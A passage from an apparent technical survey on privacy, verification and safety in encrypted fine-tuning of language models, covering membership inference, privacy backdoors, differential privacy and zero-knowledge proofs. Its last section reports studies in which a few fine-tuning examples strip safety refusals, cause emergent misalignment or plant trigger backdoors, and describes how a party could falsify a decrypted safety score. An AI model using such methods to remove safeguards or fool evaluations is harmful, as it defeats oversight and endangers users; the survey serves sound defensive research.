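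After three epochs, the best attack on Llama-2 7B reached an AUC of 0.765 on the news articles, 0.721 on the conversations and 0.775 on the medical questions. Without the comparison to the base model, it reached only 0.689 on the medical questions. An AUC of 0.775 leaves a lot of doubt about any one patient, but it is an average, and some records may be much easier to recognise. The attackers had the complete adapter and base model, as the developer would if the hospital handed over A and B.

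After ten epochs the best AUC approached 1. In ordinary fine-tuning, people notice this kind of overtraining because the loss on held-out examples starts to rise. A server working on ciphertexts can't see the loss, so an encrypted run could easily go on too long unless the hospital monitors the loss, as in HETAL.

Ran and colleagues also found two simple ways to reduce the risk. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154 with little loss of quality, even at a rate of 95%. Placing adapters only in the attention layers also helped. On the news articles, this gave an AUC of about 0.60, compared with 0.765 for adapters in all layers. Rho and colleagues put their encrypted adapters in the attention layers, so their model may leak less than one with adapters everywhere, but they did not test this. Dropout should also work under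 encryption, because the server can multiply ciphertexts by unencrypted zeros and ones. Neither measure guarantees protection against a better attack.

### Getting the model to repeat its training data

In training-data extraction, the attacker doesn't have the record and tries to make the model write it out. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) counts a text as memorised if it appears in the fine-tuning data and some prompt makes the model generate it with high probability. This test alone can mislead. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will repeat almost any text if the prompt contains it, so researchers also have to try similar texts from outside the training set.

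*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* found adapters "highly resistant to data extraction attacks", even with looser criteria for memorisation. According to *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), memorisation increases with the adapter's rank and then levels off. These findings are compatible with Ran and colleagues' results, because recognising a record is easier than reproducing one. A hospital that shares a small adapter after a short training run probably exposes few records word for word, but it may well reveal whose records it used.

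### Base models altered to retain data

These measurements assume that nobody has tampered with the base model. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that whoever supplies the model can alter its weights so that fine-tuning stores individual training examples in the weights, where they remain through the end of training. They reconstructed dozens of examples from the weights of fine-tuned image and text models. They could also query a fine-tuned model and tell with 100% accuracy whether an example had been in the training set.

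Feng and Tramèr fine-tuned whole models and left adapters for later work. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a related attack that worked about equally well when the transformer blocks had rank-8 adapters, though it also needed a trainable component next to the embedding layer. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered open language models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Just by querying a fine-tuned version, they recovered, word for word, up to 76.3% of the 5,000 user questions in its training data. The altered models did about as well as the originals on general tests, so a customer would have had little reason to suspect them. The attack depends on a common default setting that trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, so training only on the answers would presumably weaken it.

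Encryption by itself doesn't prevent such attacks, because the server carries out the same training steps on ciphertexts. The weight-encrypted arrangement is the most exposed, since the developer supplies weights that nobody else can inspect and later decrypts the results. In the data-encrypted and split arrangements, any stored records stay with the hospital until it shares the adapter or lets the developer query the model. In the joint-key arrangement, the developer can't decrypt anything without the other key-holders. Nobody appears to have tried these attacks under homomorphic encryption, and they might need changes to work there, because polynomial approximations would replace some of the functions they rely on.

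Wen and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, recommend that developers publish checksums so that users can detect altered copies of public models. Checksums help against a contractor that swaps the model, but not against a developer that altered its own model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the finished adapter, whatever attack they use. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible adapters. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

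Pr[training on D gives an adapter in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives an adapter in S] + δ

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions, such as 0.00001. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training set. Ignoring δ, seeing the adapter can raise this to at most 73% if ε is 1, and to at most 99.99% if ε is 9.

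Some organisations have used privacy budgets (ε) above 9, assuming that real attacks stay far below the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr came close to that limit with their altered models, so a hospital that doesn't trust the developer needs a small ε.

The standard training method is DP-SGD, which *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) sets out as follows:

1. Calculate a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
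2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to each number, and divide by the size of the batch.
4. Update the weights with the result.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the weights, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Every step uses up part of the budget. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, which adds the noise to the average gradient, its standard deviation is proportional to

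√(T · log(3/δ)) / (ε · N)

for T training steps on N records. Four times as many steps need twice as much noise, while ten times as many records need only a tenth, so a small clinic loses more accuracy than a large hospital. The guarantee also applies to single records. If patients have several records each, the hospital should clip each patient's combined gradient.

Noise causes particular trouble in adapters because the model multiplies A by B. If training adds errors E and F to them, the product becomes

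(A + E)(B + F) = AB + AF + EB + EF

so each matrix magnifies the error in the other. Ran and colleagues tried differential privacy on Llama-2 and found that it did not reduce the risk while keeping the model useful. Better training methods can help. In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026), Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier with ε at 1, and their method beat the best earlier one by 16.83% in test accuracy.

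### Clipping and noise under encryption

In the split arrangement, the hospital calculates the adapter's gradients in plaintext and can use ordinary DP-SGD. In the other arrangements, the gradients are encrypted, and clipping them takes a comparison, a square root and a division. The server also can no longer use the product (XA)ᵀG to add up a whole batch's gradients at once, because clipping requires each record's gradient separately.

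Zhou and colleagues estimate that clipping raises the number of sequential multiplications in each training step from about 8 to about 24. Clipping can also fail unnoticed. If a gradient falls outside the range where the polynomial that replaces division is accurate, the clipped gradient may be far too large, which would break the privacy guarantee.

Adding noise is easy under encryption, but if the server chose the noise, it could account for it when it later saw the adapter. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the hospital chooses the noise for every step in advance, encrypts it and sends it with the records. The hospital still has to trust the server to add it.

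To avoid clipping, they add a penalty to the loss that keeps the weights small, so they can calculate in advance how large a gradient can get. They tested this on a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, with ε at 1 and 128-bit security:

| Method | Time per step, 50 threads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise at every step | 1,813.5 s | 93.77% |
| No clipping, noise at every step | 350.5 s | 93.97% |
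| Noise added only to the finished model | 351.1 s | 73.87% |

A hospital that trains normally and adds all the noise at the end saves hardly any time compared with the method without clipping, and loses 20 percentage points of accuracy. In the tests, the accuracy of the method without clipping was at most 1.82% lower than that of ordinary differentially private training on unencrypted data. This difference includes the accuracy lost to encryption and to dropping the clipping step, but not the accuracy lost to differential privacy itself.

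The proof covers only convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Training a transformer adapter is not a convex problem, so the server would still have to clip encrypted gradients, and nobody appears to have published a system that does this. The noise becomes part of the encrypted message, so a hospital that shares a decrypted CKKS adapter still needs to add separate noise to protect its key.

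### Several hospitals training together

In federated fine-tuning, each hospital trains the adapter on its own machines without encryption and sends the server only the changes to the adapter. The server averages the changes and returns the result for the next round. Every hospital needs a copy of the base model, so this method suits public models better than secret ones.

The changes to the adapter's weights can reveal the user's records. The gradient for the adapter matrix A is Xᵀ(GBᵀ), so each of its columns is a linear combination of the rows of X, which represent the tokens in the text. The DAGER attack checks each token in the vocabulary to see whether its vector lies in the span of those columns.

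If the hospitals encrypt their changes under a common key, the server can average them without reading any of them, but the hospitals still see the average. If there are only two hospitals, and one contributed a 3 to an average of 4, it can work out that the other contributed a 5. With more hospitals, all but one would have to work together to calculate the remaining hospital's contribution this way.

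In *FedShield-LLM*, Mia and Amini (2025) used this method to fine-tune Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights for three clients. Encrypting an adapter took about 15 seconds per client. Their security proof assumes that the server doesn't have the private key, but in their experiments the server used that key to decrypt and test the averaged model. A server with the key could also decrypt each client's changes.

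Mia and Amini rely on pruning, which sets the smallest changes to zero, to limit what the decrypted adapter reveals. They add no differential privacy. They ran the DAGER attack on unencrypted changes at different pruning levels and scored how well the reconstructed words matched the original text. The score was 0.56 without pruning, 0.59 with half the values pruned and 0.45 with 70% pruned. They attribute the rise at 50% to shorter, more repetitive reconstructions. But the share of the original words that the attack recovered also rose, from 49% to 52%, so pruning half the values gave no visible protection.

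### Encrypting only part of the adapter

*SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) encrypts only the part of A expected to reveal the most. Each client scores every input feature by the size of its weights in A and the size of its values in the client's own data, and the server combines the clients' rankings into a common list. In the main language-model test, with 50 clients and OpenLLaMA-3B, clients encrypted between 0.125% and 0.5% of A. The server received B and the rest of A unencrypted.

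This reduced the average encryption time by 99.87% compared with encrypting the whole adapter. But full encryption took 311 to 653 seconds per client in their version, while Mia and Amini needed about 15 seconds for what they describe as 30 million numbers. The hardware differed, but inefficient packing may explain much of the saving. If so, hospitals have less reason to leave most of the adapter unencrypted.

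When clients encrypted at least 0.125% of A, DAGER recovered nothing. The table shows results with only 0.03% encrypted, on short film reviews. A score of 100 means every word matched.

| Protection | 4 texts per batch | 8 texts | 16 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 61.1 | 10.3 |
| Random noise | 86.3 | 80.3 | 68.6 |
| MaskCrypt, an earlier selective method | 89.2 | 61.5 | 10.9 |
| SHE-LoRA | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

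The adapter in this test had rank 256, so the gradient for A had 256 columns and the attack could not separate more than 256 different tokens. This probably explains why the unprotected scores fall with larger batches. At rank 8, the same attack should fail on anything longer than a few words, even without encryption.

SHE-LoRA's protection may also be weaker than the scores indicate. In a layer with 3,200 input features, encrypting 0.125% of them hides four. An attacker who knew which four were missing could leave them out and check the tokens against the other 3,196. Liu and colleagues rearrange the features to hide the encrypted positions, and credit this rearrangement with much of the protection. The security therefore depends partly on keeping those positions hidden, which semantic security doesn't cover. All clients also share one private key, so a server that obtained it from any client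 could decrypt what the others had encrypted.

The scores for random noise are weak evidence about differential privacy. Liu and colleagues used noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.001 and did not tie it to any ε. With 8 or 16 texts, the attack did better with noise than without it, which is hard to explain. Federated fine-tuning is a convenient setting for differential privacy, because each hospital can clip its gradients and add noise before encrypting anything. If the hospitals trust one another, each can add a small share of the noise, since the server never sees a single hospital's changes. Otherwise each has to add the full amount, and the total variance grows in proportion to the number of hospitals.

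## Checking that the agreed computation was run

The hospital has to trust the server to add the noise it prepared, use all the records, run the agreed number of steps and return the resulting adapter. Homomorphic encryption doesn't let the hospital check any of this.

The server can change an answer without having the key or knowing what the answer is. For example, the toy ciphertext (579, 556) decrypts to 5. If the server adds the scale, 100, to the second number, the ciphertext becomes (579, 656). The hospital then subtracts 579 × 7 from 656 to get −3,397, adds 4,000 to get 603, and reads that as 6.

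The ciphertexts in every homomorphic encryption scheme are malleable, because a server has to be able to change them in order to compute on them.

In the weight-encrypted arrangement, a contractor that can't read the weights W can still change them. It can add a matrix Δ of its choice to get an encryption of W + Δ. It can also replace the weights completely, because the public key lets anyone make new ciphertexts. If it guessed which open model the developer had started from, it might train an adapter on that model and add the product AB of the adapter's matrices to the encrypted weights.

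The server could also alter the encrypted training labels, mislabeling patients without reading any of their records. If (0, 1, 0) marks the second of three diagnoses, rotating the ciphertext by one place gives (1, 0, 0), which marks the first.

Systems for encrypted fine-tuning generally assume that the server runs the agreed computation. In Felid, Zhang and colleagues assume a server that "honestly follows the protocol". According to *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023), virtually all homomorphic schemes and applications make this assumption.

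Cheating can also expose secrets. The evaluation key, which encrypts s², looks like any other ciphertext, so a server could present it as a result and learn about the secret key from the decrypted answer. Viand and colleagues describe this attack for BGV, an exact scheme related to CKKS. In the weight-encrypted arrangement, the developer would face a similar risk because it decrypts values for the fine-tuning party. Noise flooding would not prevent the attack, because the added noise hides the small error in a result but not the result itself.

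### Checks hidden in the encrypted data

Authentication tags, which Muse uses to catch cheating clients, could also catch a cheating server. Under homomorphic encryption, the tag must stay valid through the agreed computation and no other. Such tags exist, but Viand and colleagues found serious limits. One scheme did not allow the result of a multiplication to be multiplied again. Only the data owner can create tags for new inputs, so the tags don't cover base weights that the server supplies.

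A related method hides test values among the data. VERITAS, which Chatel and colleagues published in 2024, can encrypt a message m as (v₁, m, m, v₂), where the data owner already knows the correct results for v₁ and v₂. After decryption, the owner checks these two results and checks that both copies of m gave the same answer. The server doesn't know which slots contain the tests. This method adds almost no time to some computations and makes others tens of times slower.

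*Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (Cheon and Jang, 2025) showed that a server with a fully homomorphic scheme can always forge a result that passes these checks. The server can do this without learning where the tests are, because it does the necessary calculations on encrypted values. Limiting the number of multiplications in a row could block such forgeries, but training a transformer on ciphertexts needs bootstrapping, which removes that limit.

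In fine-tuning, the hospital also can't work out the correct result for a hidden test value, because it would have to run the training step itself and doesn't have the base weights.

### Proving the operations on ciphertexts

A more general remedy is for the server to prove that it performed the agreed operations on the ciphertexts. It usually does this with a SNARK, a short proof. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating a large computation.

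Additions and multiplications are easy to write as equations, but rounding is harder. If the server divides 60,702 by a scale of 100 after a multiplication and gets 607, it must also supply the remainder, 2, to prove the division was correct. The proof then has to show that 607 × 100 + 2 = 60,702 and that the remainder is between 0 and 99. Without this range check, the server could claim a quotient of 500 and a remainder of 10,702. A real ciphertext has thousands of coefficients that each need range checks, and key switching requires additional range checks.

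Viand and colleagues measured the overhead of four existing proof systems. In one test, the server subtracted a secret number from an encrypted one, squared the result, reduced the modulus and added noise. These steps took 0.014 seconds without a proof.

| Proof system | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 8,698 s | 576 s |
| Aurora | 5,028 s | 106 s |
| Groth16 | 634 s | 0.002 s |
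| Rinocchio | 443 s | 0.18 s |

Even the fastest proof took about 30,000 times as long as the computation. Groth16 and Rinocchio also needed a one-time setup, which took 642 and 57 seconds respectively.

Most proof systems work with numbers modulo one large prime, so using them to emulate the polynomial arithmetic of ciphertexts takes a lot of computation. In *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) instead prove statements about the polynomials directly. Their method uses a modified version of CKKS that runs about 20% slower than standard CKKS. In 2025, they estimated that an earlier version of the method would need 25 seconds to prove one ciphertext multiplication on up to 48 processor threads.

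The tests of the new version used three small neural networks, each with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs. Each network classifies 4,096 encrypted examples at once. The largest needs 192 ciphertext multiplications, and its range proofs took 5 minutes and 54 seconds on a single thread. The 2025 version would have taken at least 80 minutes on 48 threads. Another part of the proof, about 170 megabytes in size, shows that the server connected the operations in the agreed order.

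Cascudo and colleagues measured the range proofs from start to finish but estimated the other parts from their components. They have not yet timed a complete verifier, though its main building blocks each took at most two seconds. The networks make predictions rather than train, and they don't need bootstrapping because they have only two multiplications in a row.

Some researchers instead have the server compute the proof under encryption. This can be faster, but it needs exact arithmetic on the hidden values, so according to Cascudo and colleagues it can't work with CKKS. Only someone with the decryption key can check such a proof, and a server that learns whether its proofs pass may be able to exploit that information.

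### A cheaper check for the split arrangement

In the split arrangement with public base weights, the hospital can check the server's products with a method called Freivalds' algorithm.

Suppose W has the rows (4, 1) and (2, 5), and the hospital sends x = (1, 2). The correct product xW is (8, 11). The hospital secretly picks two random numbers, r = (3, 2), and multiplies W by them to get (14, 16). It then calculates the same quantity in two ways:

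- from its own input: 1 × 14 + 2 × 16 = 46
- from the server's answer: 8 × 3 + 11 × 2 = 46

If the server had returned (8, 12), the second line would have given 48. The wrong answer (10, 8) would pass, but the server doesn't have r, so it could find such an answer only by luck. If the random numbers come from a large range, the chance of this is negligible.

Multiplying W by r takes as much work as multiplying one row by W. A record of 128 tokens has 128 rows, and the hospital can check them all with the same r, so the check takes roughly 1% of the work of recomputing the product. The products GWᵀ in the backward pass have the same form, so the hospital can check them the same way.

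Frery and colleagues' version of the split arrangement returns approximate products, so the two sides would not match exactly. The hospital would have to either accept small differences, which would let a server make equally small changes undetected, or choose larger parameters that keep every digit.

A model that writes text handles one token at a time, so checking a multiplication with Freivalds' algorithm takes as much computation as doing it. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by encoding the weight matrix W in advance with an error-correcting code. The code spreads any mistake over many positions, so the client only has to check a few at random. Anyone can do the encoding, because it depends only on the public weights.

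Maverick can also keep the input secret without homomorphic encryption. The client adds a random mask to x, the server multiplies the sum by W at full speed, and the client subtracts the mask's contribution. The client creates its masks from a few random numbers so that this subtraction takes little computation. For a matrix 16,384 numbers wide, hiding the input and checking the answer took the client 7 milliseconds, compared with 135 for doing the multiplication itself.

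Merbaum and colleagues designed Maverick for inference. Since training uses the same kinds of products, a similar method might replace homomorphic encryption in the split arrangement when the base model is public. It would not help a developer with secret weights, because the client needs W to prepare the checks.

### A zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning

If one party may see both the weights and the data, it can fine-tune the model without encryption and prove that it did so correctly. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, also known as VeriLoRA, which uses zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

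The prover first commits to the base weights, the adapter, the training examples and the intermediate results of the calculation. The commitment hides these values from the verifier and prevents the prover from changing them later. The system uses Hyrax commitments, which let the prover reveal a single value calculated from the committed values without revealing the values themselves.

Most of the computation in the forward pass is matrix multiplication. For each claim that C = AB, the prover turns the three matrices into polynomials, and the claim becomes a statement about a very long sum. The sumcheck protocol shortens this sum by having the verifier fix one variable at a random value in each round, until the claim concerns a single random point. The prover reveals the three polynomials' values at that point, and the verifier checks that they are consistent. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices,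 this takes 36 rounds, and a false claim has practically no chance of passing.

Softmax and the activation functions don't fit this method, so the system uses lookup tables that list every allowed input with its correct output. A small table for squaring contains the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and combines each pair into one value by adding 10 times the output to the input. The table becomes 0, 11, 42 and 93. A prover that claimed 2² = 5 would get 52, which isn't in the table.

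The prover shows that all its hidden values come from the table without revealing which ones it used. If they are 11, 42 and 42, it commits to the counts 0, 1, 2 and 0 for the four table entries. The verifier picks another random number β, and the prover shows that

1/(β + 11) + 1/(β + 42) + 1/(β + 42) = 1/(β + 11) + 2/(β + 42)

The left side comes from the hidden values and the right side from the table and the counts. If any hidden value is not in the table, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

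The tables in *zkLoRA* have 65,536 entries. Softmax inputs cover too wide a range for one table, so the prover splits each input into five parts that sum to it, looks up the exponential of each part, and multiplies the results. This works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials.

The backward pass uses the same tools, with extra tables for the derivatives of the activation functions and separate proofs for transposing matrices and multiplying them entry by entry. The last proof covers the update, in which the prover multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate and subtracts the result from A and B. This update is simpler than AdamW, which would also require proofs for its running averages, square roots and divisions.

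A proof of this kind shows that the computation followed the agreed formulas, so it would not reveal an error in the formulas themselves. In a Llama model, the attention output affects a layer's result both directly and through the feed-forward block. The gradient formula in Liao and colleagues' paper includes only the effect through the feed-forward block. This may be an error only in the write-up, but if their code has the same error, the proofs would still pass and the adapter would train on the wrong gradients.

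They tested six models from the Llama and OPT families, with 3 to 13 billion weights, and placed adapters only on the matrices that produce the attention values. All timings are for a training step on one example, using an A100 graphics processor:

| | Llama-3.2, 3 billion weights | OPT, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the commitments | 156 s | 554 s |
| Creating the proofs | 122 s | 249 s |
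| Checking the proofs | 1.9 s | 3.7 s |
| Size of the commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |

Liao and colleagues do not report the size of the proofs separately. If every step needs the same time and data, three epochs on 1,000 records would take about 10 days for the smaller model and 28 days for the larger one. The verifier would need from 1.5 to just over 3 hours and would receive 400 to 700 gigabytes of commitments. Reusing the commitments to the frozen base weights could reduce this.

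Newer proof systems are probably faster. One of them, Anthropic's FlashProve, covers only inference. According to Merbaum and colleagues, it takes 58.8 seconds on one H100 processor to prove how Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights, computed a single token after a 1,024-token prompt. Checking the proof takes about 21 seconds.

The verifier could also save time by checking only some of the steps. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier system, VeriML, in which the provider commits to its intermediate states and then proves randomly chosen steps. If a run has 3,000 steps and the verifier checks 30 of them, it would catch a contractor that skipped a tenth of the steps about 96% of the time, but would catch one that added its own change to the adapter in a single step only 1% of the time.

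### Combining the proof with encryption

The proofs in *zkLoRA* hide the weights and the data from the verifier, but the prover needs both in readable form. The prover therefore can't be a contractor that neither the model owner nor the data owner trusts with its secrets. The system would better suit a hospital that fine-tunes a public model itself and has to show a regulator which records it used.

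A proof for encrypted fine-tuning would have to cover the operations on ciphertexts. The server would no longer need lookup tables for softmax, since it already replaces softmax with additions and multiplications. But it would have to prove the rounding, key switching and bootstrapping that accompany those operations, on ciphertexts much larger than the numbers they encrypt. Nobody appears to have published such a proof.

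The results of Cascudo and colleagues give a rough idea of how long proving would take. Their range proofs took about 1.8 seconds per multiplication, while HETAL's server performed one in 1.6 milliseconds, so proving took over a thousand times as long as computing. At that ratio, the proof for one of Felid's 650-second training steps would take more than a week. The hardware was very different and proofs can run on many processors at once, but Felid also requires bootstrapping, which the tests did not include.

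Who holds the key determines what the proof must hide:

| Arrangement | Who proves | Who checks | What the proof must hide from the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-encrypted | Server | Data owner | The base weights |
| Split, with public weights | Server | Data owner | Nothing |
| Weight-encrypted, customer | Data owner | Developer | The records |
| Weight-encrypted, contractor | Contractor | Developer or data owner | The records, if the developer checks, because it can decrypt them |
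| Joint-key | Server | Any key-holder | Nothing, as long as no key-holder can decrypt alone |

Cascudo and colleagues have not yet built a zero-knowledge version of their system. They expect standard techniques to provide one and suggest combining it with circuit privacy when a server computes with a secret model.

In the weight-encrypted arrangement, the hospital could also use such a proof to show that a ciphertext it wants decrypted came from the agreed loss calculation and isn't a stolen weight. This would work even if the hospital had added a random number to hide the result from the developer.

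### Correct training on the wrong inputs

A proof of computation shows that the output follows from some set of inputs. Viand and colleagues note that such a proof can guarantee very little if the server may choose secret inputs. Suppose the server agrees to calculate x·w₁ + w₂, where x is the hospital's encrypted number and the server supplies w₁ and w₂. It could set w₁ to zero and w₂ to whatever answer it wanted, and its proof would still be valid.

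Viand and colleagues suggest that the server first commit to its weights. The client can then test the model on examples with known answers, and every later proof must show that the server used the same weights. In fine-tuning, the developer could commit to the base weights and the hospital to its records, and the proof would show that the adapter was computed from both. This would assure the client about the model and the dataset, as Jin and colleagues ask.

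The proof also has to cover how the prover picks examples for each step. Liao and colleagues list proofs for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but none for this choice. Without one, a prover could train repeatedly on the same few records and skip the rest. The parties could prevent this by agreeing, before training begins, on a random seed that fixes the order of the examples and the starting values of A.

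Proofs can also include conditions on the inputs. For example, they can require every number to lie within a range, which stops a server from supplying huge values that make decryption fail. The hospital's proof could show that each record carries a valid signature from its records system. But someone has to write each condition as a formula, and nobody can write a formula for whether a set of medical notes will teach a model something harmful.

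If someone swaps the labels of two diagnoses before the hospital commits to its records, every proof will pass, and the model will learn to confuse the two diseases.

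## Whether an unverified party can change how the model behaves

A hospital fine-tunes a model to change what it does, so the developer can't forbid all changes. Someone has to separate the changes both sides want from the ones they don't, usually by reading the training examples or testing the finished model. Encryption hides the examples from the developer and any contractor, and in most arrangements the developer can't read the adapter either.

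The systems of Rho and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues train two-layer classifiers, which can misdiagnose a patient but can't produce instructions for building a weapon. Models that write text are more dangerous, and servers can already run them on encrypted prompts.

### How little data it takes

Companies train their chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that customers could undo this training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. They then sent it 330 other harmful requests from 11 prohibited categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The share graded most harmful rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0% in only five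 weight updates, and 50 examples raised it to 80.3%.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. After one epoch on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of answers graded most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. A hospital acting in good faith could make its model less safe without noticing.

Training on one narrow kind of bad answer can also change how a model responds to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that roughly 20% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.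 The misaligned answers ranged from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect with 6,000 wrong answers in each of several other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. Drake and Eberstadt report that in mixtures of right and wrong answers, about 25% wrong answers were enough to produce the effect for health advice, compared with about 75% for code.

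Real patient notes are probably less risky than such invented answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning them on synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did.

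The training method also affects how often the model gives misaligned answers. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on the insecure code, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned with a rank-32 adapter, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Encrypted systems use adapters for speed, so they may be using the riskier method for this kind of data. But full fine-tuning isn't generally safe either, since it produced misaligned answers about a fifth of the time when the training data was openly harmful medical advice.

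An attacker can plant a backdoor with few examples even when the rest of the data is sound. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. For every model, 250 doctored documents were enough to make it write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

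Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of doctored examples determined whether this worked, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A hospital therefore can't rely on a large set of clean records to offset a few doctored ones.

Inspection can miss training data that weakens a model's safeguards, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

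### Who can test the finished model

Testing easily catches the cruder changes. If a model used to refuse almost every harmful request and now answers 88.8% of them, a few test requests will reveal the change. But the tester has to read the model's answers, and whether they can depends on who holds the decryption key.

In the weight-encrypted arrangement, the developer can decrypt the adapter, add it to the base weights and run any test it likes before releasing the model. The hospital loses some privacy in this process, because the adapter may reveal whose records it was trained on. The hospital could also keep training after the test, since the encrypted weights are on its own machines. But it still needs the developer to decrypt each prediction, so the developer could require proof that the prediction came from the tested adapter.

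In the data-encrypted arrangement, only the hospital can read the model's answers. The hospital can therefore test whether a contractor has damaged the model, but the developer can't test whether the hospital has removed the safeguards.

The split arrangement gives the developer even less control. The adapter stays on the hospital's machine, so the developer doesn't hold it even as a ciphertext. If the hospital handed over an adapter for testing, it could later use a different one, and the server would still receive the same kind of encrypted activations. The developer's only control would be to stop serving the hospital.

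In the joint-key arrangement, the hospital and the developer could agree to decrypt a test score and nothing else.

### Scoring an encrypted adapter

To get such a score, the server would run its own test prompts through the model with the encrypted adapter. At the speed of Belfort's Bel-0, writing 100-token answers to the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues used would take about six hours on eight graphics processors, not counting the extra work for the adapter. The server would also have to grade encrypted answers that nobody can read. Running a second large model on them would take many more hours, so a simpler measure would be more practical, such as the average probability that the model begins its answer with a refusal. Protected hardware could run the test much faster if both sides trusted it.

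The developer then needs a reason to believe the decrypted score. In the toy scheme with the key 7, the ciphertext (579, 556) decrypts to 5. Suppose this is the number of harmful test requests that the model answered, and that the developer's share of the key is 3 and the hospital's is 4. To decrypt the score, the developer calculates 579 × 3 = 1,737 and the hospital calculates 579 × 4 = 2,316. Subtracting both from 556 gives −3,497, and adding 4,000 gives 503, which decodes to 5.

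If the hospital reports 2,816 instead of 2,316, the same calculation ends at 3, which rounds to 0. The model appears to have passed, and the developer can't tell that the number is false. A hospital that wants the model to pass can therefore change the score during decryption, so the developer can't rely on the score unless the hospital attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it used its real share of the key.

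In the data-encrypted arrangement, the hospital decrypts the score by itself and could report a different number. The server could prevent this with a tag like the ones Muse uses. It would multiply the encrypted score by a secret number, add another secret number, and ask the hospital to decrypt both the score and the result. With a score of 5 and the secret numbers 6 and 11, the result is 41. To claim a score of 0, the hospital would have to return 11, but it doesn't know the secret numbers and can't work them out from 5 and 41, because many other pairs give the same result. If the server chose them from a large range, the hospital would have almost no chance of guessing correctly.

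The tag protects only the developer. A dishonest server could send a number from a patient's record instead of the score, so the hospital would want proof that the ciphertext contained the agreed score. The hospital would also have to add noise to both decrypted values to protect its key, so the server would have to accept small deviations in the tag.

A server that applies the adapter itself might not need to decrypt the score. It could compare encrypted numbers as HETAL does to calculate an encrypted number c that is close to 1 if the score is acceptable and close to 0 otherwise. It would then multiply the adapter matrix A by c. An adapter that failed the test would shrink almost to zero, and the model would behave like the base model again.

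These uses of tags and pass marks are inferences from how the encryption works. Nobody appears to have published a test of an encrypted adapter's behaviour, though there are related checks:

- *HE-Guardrail* (2026) looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The server compares the encrypted activations for a prompt with stored patterns for toxic content and jailbreaks. It checks prompts and not adapters.
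- *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (2023) looks for clients whose encrypted gradients lie unusually far from the others. A separate cloud platform holds the private key. The method needs several clients, so it wouldn't help with a single hospital.
- In *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (2022), each client proves in zero knowledge that its hidden model has passed a backdoor check. The check removes the least active neuron and measures whether accuracy falls. The paper's algorithm and its theorem disagree about which result means that the model is clean.

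### Limits on rank, layers and size

A developer that can't test the adapter may still be able to restrict it. In the data-encrypted arrangement, the developer's server controls the adapter's rank and which layers it applies to, and the hospital can't change either.

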